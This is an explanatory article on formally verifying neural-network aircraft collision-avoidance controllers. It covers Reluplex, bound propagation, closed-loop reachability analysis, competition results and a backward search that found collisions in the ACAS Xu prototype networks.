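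Suppose the tiny network's input is between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether its output can be between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with all trial values at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and the output equation then raises the first neuron's $f$ to 0.5. That neuron's $b$ is still 0, which breaks the link between $b$ and $f$, so the algorithm raises $b$ to 0.5 as well. The input equation then sets $x$ to 0.5 and the second neuron's $b$ to $-0.5$, for which $f = 0$ is already correct. All the conditions now hold, so the output can be in that range, with $x = 0.5$ as an example. The algorithm did not have to consider the neurons' on and off cases separately.

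Sometimes the repairs repeat without making progress, so after five repairs of the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off. Each split narrows the possible range of other variables, and a neuron whose sum can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, the algorithm identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

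General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question, two of the solvers answered none, and the best, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per question.

The main experiment checked ten properties of the prototype. The times below are totals over the networks on which Reluplex finished.

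| | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
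| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
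| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, at high speeds: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The finished runs took about ten days in total. The run for property 7, which covers the full range of all five inputs, timed out. Katz and colleagues also measured how running time grows with the size of the region, by checking whether the advisory stays the same when every input changes by at most $\delta$ from a given point. For one of the five test points, the proof took six seconds at $\delta = 0.01$ and four hours at $\delta = 0.1$.

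The counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be harmless, and the mistake was in the property. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away, which the developers decided was acceptable.

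### Bounds instead of cases

Today's leading verifiers mostly compute bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs. The simplest method passes intervals through the layers. If the input of the tiny network lies between $-1$ and 1, each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, since the network's actual output, $|x|$, never exceeds 1 here. The intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

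Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For a neuron whose sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\max(0,z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the outputs of the two neurons are at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. When the network adds them, $x$ cancels and the upper bound is 1. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the line $\alpha z$ bounds the neuron's output from below, and the verifier can adjust $\alpha$ to tighten the final result.

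In deep networks, the bounds still get looser from layer to layer. If the bounds for a region are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the region in two and bounds each half separately, which is called branch and bound. It can split on whether a neuron is on or off, or on the range of an input, which works well when there are only five inputs. Splitting the tiny network's input range at zero makes even the interval method exact, because one neuron is off in each half. Using bounds alone is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, but it may end without an answer. Branching aims to make the method complete too, meaning it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time.

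*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

One set of problems covers the same ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype, but the first four are now checked on all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all of them, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. Better hardware explains some of the improvement over Reluplex, but branching clearly matters too. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries bounds without branching, settled only 92.

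Larger networks are harder to verify than the prototype networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 problems, and on a set chosen for difficulty it settled 38 of 60. The tools are somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the people who proposed the problems had removed many easy ones.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. On the ACAS Xu problems, the organisers penalised three of the 13 tools for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. The developer of Agate, one of the three, attributed its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of problems designed to test soundness. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof, which rounding errors can cause, is much harder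 to catch. Ladner and colleagues therefore propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output proofs for others to check.

### A turn every second, and still a collision

Even a proved property does not rule out a collision. For example, a hypothetical controller that switches between strong left and strong right turns every second in a head-on encounter satisfies property 3, but it could still fail to avoid a collision.

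Let the ownship fly at 300 ft/s, with the intruder at the same altitude, 60,000 ft directly ahead and approaching at 900 ft/s. In the model of motion that Bak and Tran use, the ownship's heading swings three degrees to the left in the first second and returns to its original value in the next. Each two-second cycle moves the ownship sideways by

$$2\int_0^1 300\,\sin(3^\circ\, t)\,dt \approx 15.7 \text{ ft}.$$

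After 25 cycles, the ownship has flown about 15,000 ft forward and the intruder 45,000 ft, so the two are side by side. The ownship has drifted only 393 ft to the left, inside the 500 ft limit, and the encounter ends in an NMAC after 50 consecutive turn advisories. If the controller had kept to its first strong left turn, the ownship would have been 500 ft clear of the intruder's path after about eight seconds.

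Each of the 50 advisories is reasonable on its own, since a left turn or a right turn would resolve a head-on encounter. The fault is in their sequence, which a property of a single run of the network does not describe. Because the previous advisory determines which network is in use, one could add a property that forbids strong right immediately after strong left. But a controller that alternated one second of strong left with two seconds of weak right would satisfy this property, and the aircraft would drift just as little. Forbidding every reversal would also be unwise, since an intruder that turns may make one necessary. A list of properties chosen because they sound sensible does not guarantee safety, although engineers can also derive the required outputs from the aircraft's motion.

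Some of the ten properties could not prevent a collision even if the network satisfies them. Property 5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 ft with $\tau = 0$, where the aircraft are already in an NMAC. Property 3 applies at 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with both aircraft flying at 960 ft/s or more almost directly at each other. If they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 15 ft. Property 3 also covers only about one part in 40 million of the operating range, measured by the ranges of the five inputs. Katz and colleagues did not present these results as a proof of collision avoidance. Their future work included combining the verification with other methods to show that following the advisories avoids collisions.

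Proving properties of the prototype's network outputs did not rule out collisions. Reluplex proved properties 3 and 4 for all five networks that the controller uses in level flight, but Bak and Tran's random simulations still found collisions in level flight.

### What the proofs are good for

Unlike sampling, however dense, a proof about a network's outputs covers the inputs between the grid points on which Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table. A counterexample is just as useful to a developer, who can add it to the training data.

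Proofs of closed-loop safety also need this kind of analysis. To follow a set of encounters forward, a method must determine at every simulated second which advisories the network can issue for any state in the set. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, analyzes both the network alone and the full loop of controller and vehicle.

A verifier can also account for the system's motion if engineers build that motion into the network. The *cersyve* problems in the 2026 competition do this for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each combines the controller, the system's motion and a learned safety certificate in one large network. The verifier must show that the states the certificate marks as safe satisfy the safety constraints, and that the system cannot leave them in one step. Together these guarantee that a system starting in those states stays safe at every later step, so a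 single check covers an unlimited length of time. Three tools settled all 12 of these problems, proving six and refuting six.

Another set, LSNC-ReLU, concerns whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. Two tools settled all 80 problems, and no other tool proved any. To make the problems tractable, the proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proofs are therefore about that approximation, and they apply to the drone only if someone also bounds the approximation's error.

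## Why is it hard to follow every encounter forward in time?

Forward reachability analysis extends the bounds on a network's outputs from a single moment to a whole encounter. An engineer starts with a set of states, rather than the single state used in a simulation, and moves the whole set forward second by second. At each step, a network verifier determines which advisories the controller can issue for the states in the set. The equations of motion then give the states that the aircraft can reach one second later under each of those advisories. Finally, the program encloses those states in a shape that is easy to store, often a box (one interval per variable). That shape becomes the set for the next second.

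Write $\hat R_t$ for the computed set at time $t$, $A(\hat R_t)$ for the advisories that are possible in it, and $f_a$ for one second of motion under advisory $a$. Each new set has to satisfy

$$\hat R_{t+1} \supseteq \bigcup_{a \in A(\hat R_t)} f_a(\hat R_t).$$

No step discards a reachable state, so every real encounter stays inside the computed sets. If none of these sets contains an NMAC state, the calculation proves the whole starting set safe.

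If a computed set touches the NMAC zone, the engineer still doesn't know whether any real encounter would. For example, the closest real encounter might pass at 700 ft while the box around the reachable states extends to within 450 ft. The calculation can't distinguish this from a real NMAC, so *Closing the Loop* calls such a result inconclusive. The engineer can cut the starting set into smaller pieces and try again, or simulate single states from it to look for a real collision.

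Sets computed once a second can also miss an NMAC that occurs between two advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* covers this case by defining the reachable set for an interval of time as all the states the system can be in at any moment during the interval.

### How the computed sets grow

Boxes fit badly around sets that rotate. Take a square with side $s$ and turn it by 45 degrees. Its diagonals, of length $s\sqrt2$, now lie along the axes, so the smallest upright box around it has side $s\sqrt2$. Turn that box by 45 degrees and enclose it again, and the side becomes $2s$. After ten such steps it is

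$$s\,(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32\,s,$$

and the area is 1,024 times the original, although the rotation itself enlarged nothing. This is the *wrapping effect*.

Collision-avoidance networks involve this kind of rotation because their inputs locate the intruder relative to the ownship's heading. When the ownship turns at 3 degrees per second, the intruder's possible positions, as seen from the ownship, rotate at the same rate in the opposite direction. Rotating the box by an angle $\varphi$ (up to 90 degrees) and enclosing the result in a new upright box multiplies the side by $\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi$, which is about 1.051 for 3 degrees. A 90-degree turn takes 30 steps of 3 degrees and makes the box 4.4 times as wide. A full circle makes it about 390 times as wide. Shorter time steps make the box grow more over the same turn. Two steps of 45 degrees would only double its width, and a single step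 of 90 degrees would leave it unchanged.

One remedy is to enclose the set less often. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *concrete* analysis, which encloses the set in a box after every step, from *symbolic* analysis, which keeps the equations of several steps and solves them together. In the example of the square, solving two 45-degree steps together gives a single 90-degree turn, and the box fits exactly. But the joint problem contains a copy of the network and of the equations of motion for every step, so it soon takes a lot of computation to solve.

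Nonlinear motion adds error even without repeated boxing. Suppose an aircraft flies at 1,000 ft/s and its heading is known to within 5 degrees on either side. After one second, its possible positions form an arc, which has no area. The smallest box around the arc is 174 ft wide and 3.8 ft deep, and nearly all the positions in it are impossible. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) point out in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that if the turn rate is fixed, tracking the two components of the velocity instead of the heading makes the motion linear. But the prototype networks still take the distance and angles as inputs, and converting positions into those is nonlinear.

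A set can also cross a boundary between advisories. If the controller commands strong left in one part of the set and strong right in the rest, the two parts move apart and no single box fits both tightly. A program can cut the set along the boundary, but the boundary may have a complicated shape. It can instead apply both advisories to the whole set. This is simpler and still sound, but it adds encounters that never happen, such as the ownship turning left from a state where the network would command a right turn. With either method, the number of sets may double at each step, and 25 doublings turn one set into about 34 million.

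All of these errors are smaller when the starting set is small, but covering the operating range then takes a great many starting sets. In their simulations, Sheikhi and Bak use a ring of starting positions from 60,760 to 63,160 ft away. Dividing that ring into squares 500 ft wide, the intruder's heading into slices of one degree, and both speeds into slices of 10 ft/s gives about $3{,}700 \times 360 \times 110 \times 120$ starting sets, or 18 billion. At one second each, they would take one processor 560 years. Many of them are trivial because the intruder is already flying away at the start. For the rest, the slices are probably too wide, since errors in speed build up into errors in position.

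### Two systems with a proof

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer limit the number of sets by dividing the state space into fixed cells in advance. They run a verifier called ReluVal on each cell to find every advisory that is possible somewhere in it. They then list the cells that an encounter may have reached. At each step, they move every listed cell under each of its possible advisories and put all the cells that the result overlaps on the next list. Paths that lead into the same cell merge, so the list can never be longer than the total number of cells. The drawback is that every step rounds the result outwards to whole cells.

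The method was applied to two open-source systems, not to the 45 prototype networks. VerticalCAS, modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa, commands climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu, commands turns.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Hidden layers in each | 5 of 25 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons |
| Simplification | Intruder flies level | Ownship at 200 ft/s, intruder at 185 ft/s |
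| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions to the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Verifier time | 5.54 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Separation proved | 390 ft vertically | 1,046 ft horizontally |

The analysis of VerticalCAS starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and that of HorizontalCAS starts 80 seconds before they lose vertical separation. At every later step, Julian and Kochenderfer also add the cells at the edge of the sensing range, because an intruder may first appear there. The analysis continues after this countdown reaches zero, since an intruder flying alongside could stay a threat indefinitely. It stops when the list of reachable cells is the same as one second earlier. The list can't change after that, so if it contains no NMAC cell, safety is proven for all future time. VerticalCAS reached this point 29 seconds after the countdown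 ended, and HorizontalCAS after 115 seconds.

The proofs needed stricter assumptions about the aircraft than the design did. When the designers compute the table, they weight each pilot response by its probability, but a reachability analysis must cover every possible response, however unlikely. The HorizontalCAS proof therefore assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the commanded rate and that the intruder flies straight. When the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly, the computed set reached the NMAC zone. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks alert more often, and the proof held when turn rates differed from the assumed values by up to 0.2 degrees per second. The VerticalCAS proof tolerated more deviation. It held when accelerations differed by up to 5 ft/s², though the proved separation at the end of the countdown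 fell to 101 ft, and it failed at 6 ft/s².

HorizontalCAS could not be proved safe against an intruder as fast as the ownship. The rounding lets the intruder drift a little closer at each step than it really could, and at equal speeds these errors add up to an NMAC in the analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer expect the method to fail in general when the intruder is at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship.

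To include pilot delay, the analysis lets the pilot follow any advisory from the last few seconds and tracks those advisories along with each cell. With a three-second delay, VerticalCAS could reach a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the intruder is slightly above, the network commands a descent. But a pilot still following an older advisory climbs past the intruder, and the network then reverses its command. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof.

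To account for sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each HorizontalCAS cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship before using the verifier to find which advisories were possible there. Verification took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. Many enlarged cells allowed both strong left and strong right advisories, whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis included encounters in which the two alternate until the aircraft meet. Real sensor errors might never produce that sequence, but the method can't exclude it. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily.

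227 CPU-hours is little computation for a proof that covers all future time, but the proof applies to only one pair of speeds. Dividing the prototype's speed ranges into slices of 10 ft/s gives 13,200 pairs. If each pair took as long, the total would be 3 million CPU-hours, or about four months on a thousand processors. The prototype networks also have more than twice as many neurons as the networks in that proof, and the wide speed slices would add errors that the fixed speeds avoided.

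### Is there always an answer?

Because the number of cells is finite, the list of reachable cells must eventually include an NMAC cell or start to repeat, so the procedure always ends in principle. But its answer is about the coarse, rounded system. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a collision ever occurs in the exact system over unlimited time.

The reason is that a ReLU network in a loop can imitate a computer. Consider a machine with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or subtracts one if the counter is above zero and jumps to another instruction if it is not. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such a machine can run any computer program. A ReLU network can carry out each step exactly. For a whole number $n$, the expression $\max(0, 1-n)$ is 1 if the counter is at zero and 0 otherwise. For two yes-or-no values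 $p$ and $q$, written as 1 and 0, $\max(0, p+q-1)$ is 1 only if both are true. Now let the next state of the "vehicle" simply be the network's output, and call the program's final instruction a collision. Deciding whether a collision ever occurs then means deciding whether the program ever stops, and since Alan Turing's work of 1936 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can do this for every program. (Storing $2^{-n}$ instead of $n$ keeps the state within a bounded range, so a limited operating range does not help.)

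Checking a fixed number of steps is easier. If the motion is linear, there are finitely many sequences of advisories and on-off patterns, and each gives a linear program, so the answer is always computable in principle, even if the computation is too large to carry out. The result for unlimited time does not rule out a proof for a particular controller, as VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS show.

### The prototype networks in closed loop

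For the 45 prototype networks, researchers have tried set shapes that lose less information than boxes. A *star set* consists of a centre $c$, some direction vectors $v_i$, and linear conditions on how far one may go along each:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}.$$

To rotate a star, a program rotates $c$ and the $v_i$ and leaves the conditions unchanged, so the rotation causes no wrapping. If a ReLU neuron can be on for some points in the star and off for others, the program splits the star into two, each with one more condition. *Symbolic intervals*, which ReluVal also uses, bound each neuron by a linear formula in the network's inputs, much like the linear bounds used for a single network.

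These methods covered only small sets of starting states. Sheikhi and Bak report that an earlier closed-loop study allowed a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around chosen test cases. They also say that studies commonly assume fixed speeds, as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* does. In 2023 they thought the available tools could not solve the full problem, in which starting positions, headings and speeds can all vary, so they proposed seven easier versions that fix some of these variables.

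Each version was also run through a million random simulations. In level flight, all eight versions produced collisions, from 4 in the million to about 6,000. A sound tool therefore cannot prove any of these eight as stated. It can only find a counterexample, give up, or prove safety for part of the range. When the vertical separation was changing, six of the eight versions produced no collisions, which leaves open whether those six are true.

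### What tools could do by 2026

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition named after the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. Some of the results were:

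| Task | State variables | Control steps | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 6 | 50 | 5 of 20 | All four tools proved it, in at most 3.2 s |
| Unicycle reaches a target | 4 | 50 | 1 of 500 | Three proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 2 of 64 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Same robot, adversarial training | 4 | 30 | 2 of 64 | All four proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
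| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 12 | 50 | 3 of 64 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Airplane stays within limits | 12 | 20 | 100, 100 and 20 | Three found a counterexample |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 | 2 of 256 | Nobody settled it |

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, though Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle some much larger networks in isolation. The verifiers solved almost the same set of problems as in 2025. The robot's two controllers have the same size and task, but CORA needed 2.3 seconds for the adversarially trained one and 412 seconds for the other, so training can make a controller much easier to verify.

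The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty because the size of the starting set matters so much. JuliaReach could not settle the quadrotor problem for the full starting set, but it succeeded with a set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, a trillionth of the original volume. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to cover the full set. A pole balancing on a cart has only four state variables, but its controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors accumulate over 500 steps. CORA proved the cart-pole claim only for a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each variable.

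VerticalCAS is the competition's only problem about avoiding another aircraft, and its starting set is tiny. The intruder is between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship, which descends towards it at one of four exact rates between 19.5 and 28.5 ft/s. The encounter lasts ten seconds. The claim should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools fix a rule for choosing one. When the rule was to take the middle value each time, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the claim for the two slower descents and refuted it for the two faster ones. When the rule was to take the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the claim only for the slowest descent. In the refuted cases the aircraft come within 100 ft vertically, which the claim forbids, but these are not NMACs because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.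 Julian and Kochenderfer's cells, by contrast, covered 6,000 ft of relative altitude, using a method that suits systems of two or three variables.

Branch and bound, which made verifiers for single networks so effective, now also works on the whole loop. *Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, which chains the network and the equations of motion over all time steps into one large graph and bounds it like a single network. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron into its on and off cases or split the range of a state variable at any time step. With the same number of pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

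On 12 ARCH-COMP problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight true claims and computed reachable sets for the four false ones. CORA, the next best, handled eight of the 12 problems. On the unicycle problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while an older solver from the same line of research took over an hour. CORA was faster, at 13 seconds, probably because the unicycle's sets rotate and CLIPPER encloses its sets in boxes aligned with the axes.

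In these tests, most of the error that mattered came from the motion rather than the network. CLIPPER never split a neuron. Of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller, only seven could be either on or off within the computed sets. Faster network verifiers alone would therefore not have helped much with these problems. The balance may be different for larger networks.

The comparison uses a simplified version of the competition, in which vehicles move in straight jumps from one time step to the next. A proof or counterexample for this simplified motion may not hold for the real motion. Three of the four claims that are false in the simplified version are true in the original, where tools proved them for continuous motion. No tool solved the quadrotor problem in the simplified version, although CORA and CROWN-Reach solved the original.

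An analysis can also work forward from the starting states and backward from the unsafe ones. Akinwande and colleagues compute forward sets for most of the time steps and backward sets for the last few. The system is safe up to the horizon if no forward set touches the unsafe states and the last forward set contains no state from which the system could still reach them. For this check, the backward set must include every state from which *some* disturbance leads to the unsafe set. When the target is instead a goal the system has to reach, the backward set may include only states from which *every* disturbance leads there. An earlier outline by the same researchers, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), used only the second definition, which would leave out states from which some disturbances lead to a collision and others don't.

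Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues used them for at most a quarter of the horizon. Proving that a unicycle with a 1,000-neuron controller avoids the unsafe states took 409 seconds with 47 forward and three backward steps, compared with 2,928 seconds using forward analysis alone. The combination was slower on a cart problem that forward analysis solved in two or three seconds. On a six-variable problem, it was up to 1.75 times as fast for proving that the system avoids unsafe states, but slower for proving that it reaches a goal. These gains are also over a slow method, since three tools in the 2026 competition proved the standard unicycle claim in about ten seconds. Bak and Tran rounded the states to a grid and then searched backwards over the whole encounter.

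## What did an attempt at a complete proof find?

Each prototype network reads only five numbers. If a program rounds these numbers to a grid before the network runs, the network can receive only finitely many inputs, and an engineer can try them all. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed this *input quantisation* as an alternative to neural-network verifiers. They trained two networks on a table much like the one behind ACAS Xu, with 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each of the two speeds. That makes

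$$32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$$

states. Running the larger network, which has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons, on every one of them took 0.87 seconds. After that, checking a property only means reading through the stored outputs. The verifier ReluVal needed 171 seconds to settle one property of the same network (number 9 in the *Reluplex* list). For the smaller network it needed only 0.6 seconds, so its running time rose far more steeply with the size of the network than the time for trying every state.

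Engineers can also test the exact program that will fly, so the test includes its arithmetic errors, which many verifiers don't account for. But the aircraft must also use the rounding step. Between grid points, it behaves like the table with nearest-neighbour lookup, which worked acceptably in the simulations by Julian and colleagues. The method suits only controllers with few inputs, because each extra input multiplies the number of states.

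The phrase "quantised neural network" usually refers instead to a network whose internal arithmetic has low precision. Low precision makes verification harder. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves the problem PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, adds that research on these networks typically covers only their inputs and outputs, not the closed loop.

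Jia and Rinard's check also covered only single outputs. Bak and Tran extended the idea to whole encounters and tried to prove the prototype safe over its entire operating range. They assumed the favourable conditions already described: perfect sensors, exact and immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

### Searching backwards from the collisions

Each network has about 1.5 billion possible rounded states, even on a coarse grid with positions in 500 ft squares, headings in steps of 1.5 degrees and speeds in steps of 100 ft/s. Running the networks on every state would show which advisory they give in each one, but not how an encounter unfolds. Bak and Tran instead started from the much smaller set of states in which the aircraft have already collided, and worked backward to find how the controller could have brought them there.

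Only the relative positions and headings matter, so they place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of the collision. They then divide all the possible collisions into cells:

| Quantity | Cell size | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the ownship, within 500 ft of the intruder | 500 ft squares | 4 |
| Speed of the ownship, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 11 |
| Speed of the intruder, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 12 |
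| Heading of the ownship | 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Advisory during the last second | one of five | 5 |
| Vertical separation | level flight, or $\tau$ counting down | 2 |

The product is $4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$ cells. The program treats each cell as follows.

1. It undoes the last second. If the advisory during that second was strong right, it turns the ownship back three degrees to the left and moves both aircraft back along their paths. For a fixed turn rate this is an invertible linear map of the positions and velocity components. Applied to a star set, it gives exactly the states that lead into the cell, without the wrapping effect that enlarges boxes.
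2. It lists every rounded state that this earlier set overlaps.
3. It runs the networks on those rounded states. The controller must have issued strong right at that moment, but which network was in charge depends on the advisory before that, so the program tries all five possibilities. It keeps the parts of the set where the output is strong right and drops the rest, because there the controller would have done something else.
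4. It checks whether a part that it kept lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, where encounters begin. If so, the rounded controller can steer an encounter from a permitted start into a collision. Otherwise the program goes back to the first step with each part that it kept.

A branch of the search ends when there is nothing left to keep. In theory, a branch could continue forever without reaching the edge of the range, but Bak and Tran never saw that happen.

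In one of the collisions found, the chain starts with the aircraft 62,001 ft apart and runs for 58 steps. Near the end, the distance falls from 2,700 ft to 1,726 ft, then to 765 ft, and one second later to 309 ft.

Bak and Tran round the positions, the heading and the speeds, whereas Jia and Rinard round the network's inputs. Squares of position have straight edges, unlike the cells of a grid in distance and angle, so a program can intersect them with star sets by adding a few linear conditions. The slices of heading are still curved in terms of velocity components, so Bak and Tran cover each with a slightly larger five-sided shape. For an aircraft at 1,200 ft/s, the shape extends about 0.1 ft/s beyond the slice.

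### One theorem for each controller

Bak and Tran prove the search sound for the rounded system, meaning that if the program reports no collision from any cell, the rounded controller cannot cause one. Suppose the rounded controller could steer some encounter into a collision. The encounter's final state would lie in one of the cells, because the cells cover every collision. The state one second earlier would lie among the exact predecessors of that cell, and the program would keep the part containing this state because the rounded controller issued the advisory there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier second, back to the start of the encounter, where the program would report the collision.

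A reported collision, however, may result from the rounding. To check, the program simulates the original networks without rounding, starting from the middle of the set of states that led to the reported collision. If the aircraft collide again, the counterexample is real. If they don't, the program halves one of the grid sizes and searches again.

By the completeness theorem, repeated halving eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. The main argument assumes a small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories and all end in a collision. Because the motion is invertible, the ball still has volume when it reaches the collision zone. Once the cells are small enough, one fits entirely inside the region the ball then occupies, and tracing that cell back leads into the starting ball. If the original controller collides only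 from isolated points, the proof instead relies on the fact that computers store finitely many digits. Bak and Tran concede that this case is less practical.

The method is therefore complete in an unusual sense, because any collision it finds also occurs with the original networks, but a proof of safety covers only the rounded ones. As Bak and Tran acknowledge, the search may stop at a grid on which the rounded controller is safe while the original still has an undiscovered collision.

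### Collisions in under a minute

The attempt at a full proof failed. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision under the rounded controller in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran reran the encounters from the same starting states without rounding, the original networks also caused collisions. They published full traces of four encounters, two from this attempt and two from later attempts on narrower ranges of speed. The last column below is calculated from the published starting states.

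| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Time to NMAC | Final separation | Closest approach if neither aircraft had turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ownship, edge of the range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | 309 ft | 490 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | 254 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Fast ownship, different altitudes | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | 498.5 ft | 4,740 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 157 s | 471 ft | 75 ft |

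In the first encounter, the intruder approaches from ahead and to the left. The controller orders a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range and keeps the ownship turning right, through 102 degrees in total, until it is flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, which is eight times as fast. Bak and Tran describe a slow aircraft that gets its first warning too late. They suggest either extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre.

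The second suggestion fits this encounter better than the first, because there was enough time to avoid the collision but the controller gave poor advisories. Without any turn, the aircraft would have passed 490 ft apart, just inside the limit. A weak right turn for two seconds, starting at the first advisory and followed by straight flight, would have increased the separation to about 650 ft.

The fourth encounter would also have ended in a collision without the controller. For 86 seconds the advisory is weak left, and the ownship ends up directly ahead of the intruder, flying the same way. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the true angle changes by 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumps from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. The advisory changes to strong right and stays there until the NMAC.

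Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision, which is reasonable but untested. In their other three traces, the angle also jumps from one end of its range to the other and the advisory does not change, so the jump can't be sufficient by itself.

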